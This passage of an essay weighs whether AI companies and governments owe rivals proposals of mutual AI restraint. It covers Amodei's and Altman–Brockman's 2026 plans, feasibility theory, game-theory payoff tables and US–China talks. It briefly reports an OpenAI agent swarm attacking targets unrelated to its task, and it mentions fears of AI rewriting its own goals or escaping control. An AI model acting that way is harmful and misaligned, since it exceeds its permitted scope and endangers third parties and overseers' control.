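# Whether the duty to propose AI restraint survives when rivals will not agree

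## The proposals at issue and the duty behind them

A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the world's most capable AI systems, and each has commercial reasons not to slow down while the others carry on. One way out would be mutual restraint, meaning limits on AI development that each party accepts on condition that the others do too. Some people hold that AI companies, their leaders and their governments have a moral duty to propose such limits. The usual reply, the futility objection, is that nobody is obliged to propose restraint if the proposal will not lead to agreement, and that rivals, above all Chinese laboratories, will not agree. By the start of December 2026, the heads of two leading American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had suggested mutual limits of roughly this kind in writing.

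### What Amodei, Altman and Brockman asked for

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. The "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models, and pacing it means slowing the growth of their capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said explicitly that this does not mean halting training. Two developments had changed his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to do a good part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He thought that within six to twelve months,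 a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". This last step, which covers Chinese laboratories, is the one he hedged most, and he assigned it to governments rather than to his own company.

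On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He therefore does not want a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable systems for a set time or until some condition holds. He wants legislation that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, impose a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and set a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole.

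The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. For pacing in general, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model above a given level of capability unless safety had improved to match. He would let an agency set the levels and suggests no figures. He restated his third step as saying that the United States should coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", meaning the restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

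Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, under the company's name as well as their own. They want to limit how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

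They suggest measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

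### What counts as a proposal

Commentators tend to group all of this under "calls for a slowdown", which hides a distinction that the question of duty depends on. In a proposal, or offer, the proposer tells identified rivals or governments what limits it would accept if they accepted them too. The limits must be definite enough to accept or reject.

A company that restrains itself alone does not make its restraint conditional on its rivals'. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one, and it has put off pretraining its next model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are real delays, but they require nothing of anyone else, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presents them as experiments and not as permanent commitments. OpenAI's suspension of training and testing of its most capable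 models in September was also unilateral. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relaying a Reuters report, drew attention to the gap between Anthropic's own 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. The gap is plausibly the additional wait Anthropic would accept only if its competitors had to accept it as well. If so, Anthropic is conditionally willing to wait longer, but Amodei has put the condition to legislators and not to the competitors.

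Asking one's own government for rules is another kind of act. Amodei's five principles are a request of this sort, as is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which in September called for shared global standards led by the United States. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts with Amodei's plan, also belongs here, though it is far stricter. A domestic law can produce mutual restraint among the companies it covers more dependably than an exchange of promises, since one company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger everybody, but it does not bind a laboratory in China. A company may also ask its government to negotiate abroad, or ask for an international body with the power to slow development, as OpenAI did according to The Decoder's *OpenAI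 says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but it is then asking somebody else to make the offer.

Other statements express a hope or forecast of a slowdown but offer no terms that a rival could sign. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he would "expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns". OpenAI's *Our principles* similarly anticipates periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

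By this test, the Altman and Brockman memo comes closest to being an offer. They address it to the other leading developers and describe their refusal to trade away human control as "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Their argument that shared standards would spare cautious developers a competitive disadvantage at least implies the condition, but they leave the limits mostly unspecified. Amodei's September plan is specific about evaluators but vague about China, and may not address China at all. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argued that nobody can expect Beijing to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that within two days of the essay, China's foreign ministry had criticised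 it and President Trump had dismissed calls to slow AI down.

Amodei's rejection of a pause leaves a related gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observed that the objection about authoritarian states seems to concern America, or Anthropic, pausing while China carries on. It does not apply to a pause that China joins. He therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if, and only if, every relevant party took part, a question the blogger Scott Alexander had raised. If Amodei thinks it would be bad even then, Mowshowitz says, he should say so and rest his case on the other two objections. The request is fair, because "infeasible and undesirable" is compatible with both refusing to stop alone and refusing to stop even if rivals do, which are very different positions in a negotiation.

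### Who could owe a proposal, and on what grounds

A company can make commitments about when it trains, what it releases, how it uses its models internally and whom it lets in to inspect. It cannot commit other companies in its country or set export controls, and competition law may restrict what it can agree with a rival. A chief executive can open a conversation in a way that few others can (Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards), but a personal essay does not bind the board or, at Anthropic, whose stock is now listed, the shareholders. Employees have no limits of their own to offer, but they can press their employers to make an offer, as 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other laboratories did in July, and they can refuse to do certain work. Governments can offer the most, since only they can bind every developer on their territory, admit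 foreign inspectors or bargain over chips.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and remarked that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Both points concern who should set and enforce the terms. They are weaker objections to a duty to make an offer, because a company can state what it would accept and leave the enforcement to somebody else.

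The most direct ground for a duty to propose restraint is that the proposer adds to the risk. Amodei more or less concedes this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. By itself, this ground seems to require more than a proposal, since people who add to a danger should presumably stop, not just suggest that everyone stop. The companies' defence is that if they stopped alone, less careful developers would take their place. If that is right, it may excuse a company for carrying on, but not for failing to ask the others to stop too. If anything, it makes the silence odder, because a company that gives its rivals as the reason it cannot slow down implies that it would if they did.

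Another ground for the duty is membership of a group that could avoid the risk only by acting together. If four strangers find somebody trapped under a fallen tree that none of them can lift alone, none of them has a duty to lift it. But each still seems to have a duty to say "let's lift it together", since the four cannot act as a group until somebody speaks. This ground also applies to governments that train no models themselves but could help bring about a joint limit.

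People who defend the duty also say that asking takes little sacrifice. That removes an excuse for staying silent, but it is not quite a ground for the duty, since nobody is obliged to do everything that is easy. OpenAI says that its September suspension came "at a real competitive cost"; the memo required very little sacrifice by comparison. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei's November announcements. That is only one morning's price, but it hardly looks like a penalty. Still, an offer can bring a quarrel with one's own government or questions from competition lawyers, and it gives the other side some idea of what one would settle for. The duty is therefore weaker for anyone who would suffer heavily for speaking.

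### Two ways of describing the race

Whether a proposal could accomplish anything depends on what each side wants, and two simple models from game theory separate the main possibilities. In both, developers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

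| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A prefers to restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A prefers to race. B faces the same payoffs. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to match the other's choice. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and the two sides can be stuck in the worse one only because neither trusts the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A therefore does better by restraining only when *p* is above two-thirds.

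If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing while the other side restrains becomes the best result. A then does better by racing whether B restrains (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), and the same holds for B, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because racing is worth 3*p* + 2 to A and restraint is worth 4*p*, which is less even when A is certain that B will restrain. An offer might still be worth making, since both sides prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to a mutual race (2 each), but it would have to come with inspection and penalties strong enough to make cheating unattractive.

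The only difference is what a developer thinks it would gain by winning alone. Anyone who believes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it has reason to put that gain below 4. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it also suggests a figure below 4, and their complaint about competitive disadvantage concerns the 0. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building it first concerns the 0 as well. It doesn't show how he ranks the 4 against the gain from winning alone, which is close to what Mowshowitz wants him to say.

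The numbers are illustrative, and the table overstates the prospects of agreement because it gives both sides the same payoff of 4 from restraint. Amodei wants coordinated pacing that does not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Restraint that froze such a lead might be worth much less than 4 to the side behind, and if it were worth less than 2, that side would sensibly prefer to keep racing. It might then turn down an offer that the proposer sincerely thought fair. Does such a refusal cancel the duty to propose, change what the duty requires, or leave it unchanged?

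## What it means to call an agreement unattainable

How a refusal affects that duty depends on the kind of refusal, and people who predict one seldom specify which kind they mean. In early September, a few days before Amodei's first essay, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, stated the futility objection briefly. "We can't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He didn't explain why China's unwillingness to pause would make it impossible for Americans to do so.

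Someone who calls an agreement unattainable may be making any of four claims. The first is that agreement is impossible, whatever anyone does. The second is that the parties could agree but will not. The third is only that agreement is improbable, say one chance in twenty. The fourth is that it is out of reach now, perhaps because neither side can yet check on the other, but might not be in five years. Each claim needs its own evidence. A frank conversation with Chinese officials might establish that they will refuse this year, but it could not establish that agreement is impossible.

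Bessent's "can't" could sensibly mean that the United States cannot prudently pause alone. Like Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, that is not an argument against a pause that China joins. To rule out a joint pause, Bessent would have to show that China would not pause even if the United States committed to pausing, and he gave no evidence for that.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

Philosophers who study political feasibility distinguish outcomes that are impossible from those that are only difficult to achieve. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. They refine this idea into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if no hard constraint prevents it. A hard constraint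 is something nobody can overcome, such as a law of nature. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if someone who tried for it would be more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints. Soft constraints, such as economic arrangements, institutions and culture, make success harder but not impossible.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as probabilities. Let P(O | A) be the probability of outcome O if an agent performs action A. Then O is feasible in the binary sense if

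P(O | A) > 0 for at least one action A that some agent could perform,

and its degree of feasibility is

P(O | A\*), where A\* is the action that gives O its best chance.

She explains "best" with the example of breaking a window. To judge whether someone could break it, we consider what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they just stared at it.

Nearly any agreement between Washington and Beijing passes the binary test, so the claim of impossibility is mostly false. The main exception is an agreement that requires each side to verify the other's compliance. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that no existing technology would let the United States confirm with confidence that China had stopped. If he is right, such an agreement faces a hard constraint, but one that engineers could remove. Lawford-Smith calls constraints of this kind,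 such as a budget or the size of a workforce, time-sensitive. Similarly, she cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class, so she is able to speak it later. Agreements described as "out of reach now but not later" are often in the same position, and whether they become attainable depends partly on whether anyone works to make them so.

Lawford-Smith thinks the binary test is too weak to settle much in politics. She prefers to rank outcomes by how feasible they are and weigh that against how good they would be, so a very good outcome may be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely.

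Her scalar test also differs from an ordinary forecast because it assumes that the agent tries. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an American government will make China a serious offer of some limit, and a 30% chance that China would accept it. If agreement requires an offer, the forecaster will put the chance of agreement at 6%. An American president would be mistaken to read that figure as a measure of what he could achieve. The relevant number for him is 30%, because the 6% figure also reflects the forecaster's doubt that he will make the offer.

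### Whose unwillingness counts as a fact

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that when everyone is sure to ignore a standard, the failure may count against the people and not against the standard. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he cannot bring himself to deal with it properly. Bill is able to take it to the tip, and his lack of will would not excuse him even if everyone shared it. Some philosophers disagree, including David Wiens, who has challenged the step from "cannot bring themselves to" to "could nevertheless do". Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, defends it. The dispute has little bearing on AI restraint. A government that rejects a limit on AI because it expects to do better by racing has made a choice and cannot plead an incapacity of will.

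So a party's unwillingness does not excuse that party, but whether it can excuse another is a harder question. When Lawford-Smith asks what is feasible for an agent, she ignores the agent's own motivation, since a person who won't do something does not thereby become unable to do it. But she counts other people's motivation as part of the circumstances, and so as a soft constraint. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave their country, but taking in North Korean immigrants is much less feasible for Australia, because Australia does not control Kim. By the same reasoning, Washington and Beijing may each treat the other's reluctance, but not their own, as a fact that lowers their chances of reaching an agreement.

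Estlund also allows that other people's failures can change what one ought to do. His *Precis of Utopophobia* describes a professor who ought to accept a writing task and complete it. If he will not in fact do the writing, he ought not to accept the task. Estlund calls a requirement concessive when it arises only because someone will not meet a prior one. The companies' defence of racing is similar, since it relies on their rivals' refusal to slow down. But a company can hardly take that refusal as given if it has not asked its rivals to slow down.

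It is also odd when each side takes the other's refusal as given. Suppose American officials say that a limit is infeasible because China would refuse, and Chinese officials say the same about the United States. Both may be sincere and even right, yet nothing outside the two governments prevents the agreement. Lawford-Smith does not think this makes it feasible. She asks who could pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot, and answers that a fruit-pickers' union could, but individuals who happen to be nearby could not if most of them were unwilling. A crowd becomes an agent only when it has some way of deciding together, so she does not want her account to imply that global carbon neutrality is feasible just because each country could do its part. This supports the pessimists, since the two powers have barely any such procedure for AI. But she adds that individuals can sometimes form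 a group, provided at least one other is willing. Someone therefore has to find out whether the other side is willing.

The other side's unwillingness may also depend on one's own conduct, in which case it is hard to treat as fixed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". They take American export controls as proof that the aim is to hold China back. Reluctance with that cause could change if the United States changed its terms.

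### How pessimism confirms itself

In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, a developer expects to do better by restraining itself only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose each of two developers puts the chance at 60%. The average payoff is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for restraint and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 for racing. Both race, although each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain itself. After seeing each other race, they will probably lower their estimates, which will make restraint look even worse next time.

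Two differences between payoffs fix the threshold: the 2 that a developer loses by restraining itself alone (0 instead of 2), and the 1 that it gains by matching its rival's restraint (4 instead of 3). Restraint pays when the probability *p* of the rival's restraint is above

loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3.

Changing one payoff at a time shows how much depends on the numbers.

| Payoffs | Loss from restraining alone | Gain from matching restraint | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
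|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 3, 2 as before | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Restraining alone gives 1, not 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Winning alone gives 2, not 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Winning alone gives 5, not 3 | 2 | −1 | 2, so never |

The two developers who put the chance at 60% would both restrain themselves if the threshold fell to a half. A developer's threshold could fall that far if it decided that falling behind for a while is less bad than it had thought, or that winning with an AI system it doesn't understand is less attractive.

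The last row is the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each developer's better choice whatever it believes about its rival, so the race does not depend on pessimism. An outsider watching two developers race cannot tell which game they are in, because mistrustful players in an assurance game behave like players in a prisoner's dilemma. The race is therefore poor evidence that neither side would accept a limit.

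The threshold applies to slowing down without a guarantee. A developer that only *offers* to slow down if its rival does too doesn't risk the payoff of 0 if the rival refuses. It could sensibly make the offer even if it thought acceptance quite unlikely. But someone convinced that agreement is impossible will probably not make the offer or fund work on inspection, and will then see little sign of agreement, as they expected.

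### Refusals on both sides

Bessent's remark is weak evidence about China. It is a forecast by an official of the rival government, and he said at the same time that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". The refusals on record come from Washington at least as clearly as from Beijing. At his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An American official who cites unwillingness as the obstacle is partly describing his own government's policy.

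The most direct Chinese answers to Amodei and Altman came in December, at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, presented these remarks as a rejection of the Americans' calls, which is accurate as far as a general slowdown is concerned.

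Both men also said what they would accept. Gao thought restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals independently. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and pointed to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, so neither their refusals nor their concessions commit anyone. Gao's category isn't the same as AI systems that build their successors, since a system might build a successor without rewriting its own goals. But the two overlap enough that a negotiator would want to ask him about it.

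The strongest evidence of official refusal is older and comes from a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American and Chinese diplomats discussed the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side was courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". These accounts agree with each other, but they are all American, or at least reported by American news outlets, and a Chinese account would be useful. Yet in November 2024, in Peru, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

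Center believes that China has changed since then. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, the country has gained confidence from building capable models, and its leaders speak a little more openly about safety. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people he met on an eight-day tour of Chinese institutes and companies kept bringing up AI safety unprompted. His friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect otherwise. However, an author on a book tour meets a select audience. Center himself suspects that Beijing may see American worries as an opportunity, and let the United States worry while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

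Some American hawks hold nearly the opposite of Bessent's view. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In a longer analysis, they say that China has "a strong preference" for international arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because American courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

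If those who expect China to sign and cheat are right, an agreement is attainable but would be worth little without inspection. A person can consistently fear that China will refuse strict terms and accept lax ones. But "they'll never sign" and "they'll sign and cheat" call for different responses, and someone who switches between them whenever one is challenged is no longer making a prediction about China.

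### What the two governments have agreed

Expectations about talks changed a good deal in 2026. In May, when the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington and Beijing because of its cyberattack capabilities, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides were quietly exploring an emergency channel. Even then, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, told the paper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested that governments tend to act on new technologies after a shock rather than after years of debate, citing the test ban that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

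Four months later the formal discussions existed, at least on paper. Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Within hours the White House published a fact sheet saying that the two sides would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The fact sheet left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, fairly treats such steps as confidence-building,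 since neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build.

On 10 November, Bessent raised hopes for Trump and Xi's next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, by saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

The Shenzhen talks produced a more modest result, and each account of it comes from somebody with an interest in it. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent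 AI security risks and keep AI under human control. In its statement on the talks, China promised closer cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the American side had not yet published a statement. Trump said both leaders wanted at least a minimum of safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what those would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

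The US and Chinese governments have agreed in principle to talk and to warn each other, but it is not clear that they have begun to do either. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the Free Press Journal called the status of the dialogue and the channel unclear. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

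### Four agreements with different prospects

"China won't agree" therefore needs an object, and its truth varies a good deal with the object.

An incident hotline requires the least of either side. Both governments have already agreed to one, and the remaining work is the sort Gong described, such as settling on a common definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents that each side must report. It would be strange to call a hotline unattainable, though it could still fail through neglect.

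Shared testing is harder because each side needs institutions that can run the tests and speak with authority about the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both countries fall short. The United States began to build a classified evaluation process for cyber risks under an executive order in June, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to run it. In China, at least eight ministries, services and other bodies have a stake, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Even if both governments sincerely wanted joint tests, they would still need to decide who should take part. Bessent hoped for an exchange of "best practices", which is much less than sharing results, let alone giving the other side's experts access to an unreleased model.

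A limit on AI systems building their successors, such as the 60 to 90 days' wait that Amodei wants in American law, would require each side to give up some speed where speed matters most. Compliance would be hard to see from outside because the work happens inside the companies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong session, said that companies also may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Still, the Hong Kong panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps to build AI, and a limit on such work is the only serious one for which a senior Chinese adviser has suggested something comparable. Nobody knows whether the two sides could agree on it, because nobody has publicly proposed terms to Beijing.

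Pessimists are most persuasive about an indefinite pause, which would demand the most from both sides and need the most intrusive inspection. Bessent has rejected it, Gao and Gong object to far less demanding proposals, and even Amodei calls it undesirable. People who say that proposals of restraint are futile usually have a pause in mind, and their evidence is mostly about that. It doesn't show that joint testing or a limit on self-improvement is unattainable. Nor does a hotline bring a pause much closer, though enthusiasts sometimes talk as if it did.

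Bill, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, doubts in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that the politics will allow a serious dialogue on AI. But he considers limited cooperation realistic on some topics, including control of nuclear weapons, man-made biological catastrophes, testing of frontier models and notice of incidents. In these areas, each country is vulnerable and cannot fully protect itself alone. Such cooperation is far from an agreement to give up the competition, which he does not ask of either side.

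### What China might accept, and what its refusal would cost

Simon Goldstein and Salib (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026) think China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Its refusal therefore depends on the terms. If a mutual race were worth 2 to China, it would turn down a limit worth 1.5 that froze the American lead, but it might gladly sign one worth 2.5, perhaps one that let it catch up somewhat or that ended after a few years.

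The other way to change the answer is to make the race worth less to China than 1.5. Goldstein and Salib favour something like this. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal, so that China would no longer compare the offer with the status quo. The bargaining logic is sound, since a country that loses nothing by refusing has little reason to move. But Chinese diplomats in Geneva already saw talk of safety as a way of holding China back, and a threat to do so unless it signs would confirm their suspicion. China might sign and then look for the first chance to cheat. Whether or not the threat is wise, Goldstein and Salib's argument implies that the obstacle is the terms on offer, which the two sides could negotiate.

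How much a refusal would hurt depends on how far behind China is. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the lag at six to seven months. The research organisation Epoch, comparing models by public release date, finds an average of about seven. ChinaTalk's author thinks release dates understate the American lead by perhaps two months, since American companies often hold back their best models for a while and Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out.

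Much of China's progress seems to depend on following the Americans closely. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, which researchers call distillation, and they learn from ideas that American companies have already paid to test. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By past trends, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, which distillation cuts by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without an American leader to follow.

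So if the Americans slowed down, China would slow down somewhat too, because it would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies would lose a chunk of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their computing power or methods were limited, and that they would probably keep their lead if they only delayed releasing new models. The payoff from restraining oneself alone is therefore above 0. If it is 1, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half.

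These estimates deserve some caution. IFP calibrated its figure for distillation on what the author calls scarce evidence. China appears closest in coding, the skill most useful for AI that builds AI, so the average lag may overstate the American lead in the area that worries Americans most. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If these efforts succeed, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also slow China less. Still, Bessent's view that a pause means China pulls ahead does not follow from China's refusal alone. Whether China would pull ahead also depends on how long the pause lasts and what Chinese companies still have left to copy.

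This evidence is slightly awkward for someone who wants an agreement, because ChinaTalk's author takes it to show that the United States could regulate its own companies without one. If so, the futility objection is somewhat weaker, since a proposer would have less to fear from being refused.

### Forecasts and the people who gain from them

Published forecasts of a US-China agreement on AI are mostly given in words rather than numbers. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement. That was true, and the September summit did not really change it. The Asia Society expects a process that takes at least one to two years and does not end in a single bilateral arms-control treaty. Neither forecast rules out a series of smaller understandings, and the Asia Society seems to expect something like that.

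For their post "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty", the Harris brothers of Gladstone AI interviewed people who have negotiated arms control treaties. Negotiators know things about the subject that philosophers and software executives do not, but the weight of the interviews depends on how many people the brothers asked and how they chose them. Shapira took the brothers to mean that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are. When he suggested to Jeremie Harris that a treaty was not a plausible solution, Harris agreed, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. That obstacle is in Washington, and it applies only to treaties in the strict constitutional sense. The Peru and September understandings needed no Senate vote.

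Harris expects negotiations. He thinks a rogue AI system will eventually kill many people, and he imagines a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He believes Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi and would need a way to verify that China had stopped. This is a forecast that agreement is unattainable now but will become possible after a disaster. On that reading, the interviews are as much an argument against waiting for the other side to be ready as they are against a treaty, because the means of verification would have to exist before the disaster.

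AI companies benefit if everyone believes that agreement is impossible, because they can go on doing something very profitable while regretting it. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post that seems to predate Amodei's September essay, observes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had all said they would slow down if they could, or wished for more time, and had insisted that coordination could never happen. It calls the latter "an awfully convenient belief". Officials who would rather not regulate also benefit, as do Chinese companies, which can point to the Americans just as the Americans point to them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of having long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

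The belief that agreement is unattainable may still be true. The negotiators whom the Harris brothers interviewed have no obvious stake in it, and optimists have interests of their own. Gong clearly suspects that the leading companies want a slowdown because they lead. But a convenient belief deserves more scrutiny than an inconvenient one, particularly when the people who hold it are among the few who could test it. One reply to the post suggests they could do so by signing a call for a ban on superintelligence, which could state openly that any commitment applies only if the world coordinates. An executive who is certain that the world never will could sign such a statement without expecting to give up any training time.

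## The argument that a hopeless proposal is not owed

Signing such a statement might still achieve nothing, and people rarely think they must do something useless. In steps, the futility objection runs as follows:

1. The duty to propose restraint exists only for the sake of an agreement.
2. The proposal will not bring an agreement.
3. A duty lapses when carrying it out cannot serve its purpose.
4. So nobody has a duty to propose restraint.

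The argument looks valid, but it shifts from "will not" to "cannot". One repair is to say that the proposal *cannot* bring an agreement, which is mostly false, since hardly any agreement between Washington and Beijing is strictly impossible. The other is to say that a duty lapses as soon as carrying it out *will not* serve its purpose. That makes the argument valid, but that premise is much harder to believe.

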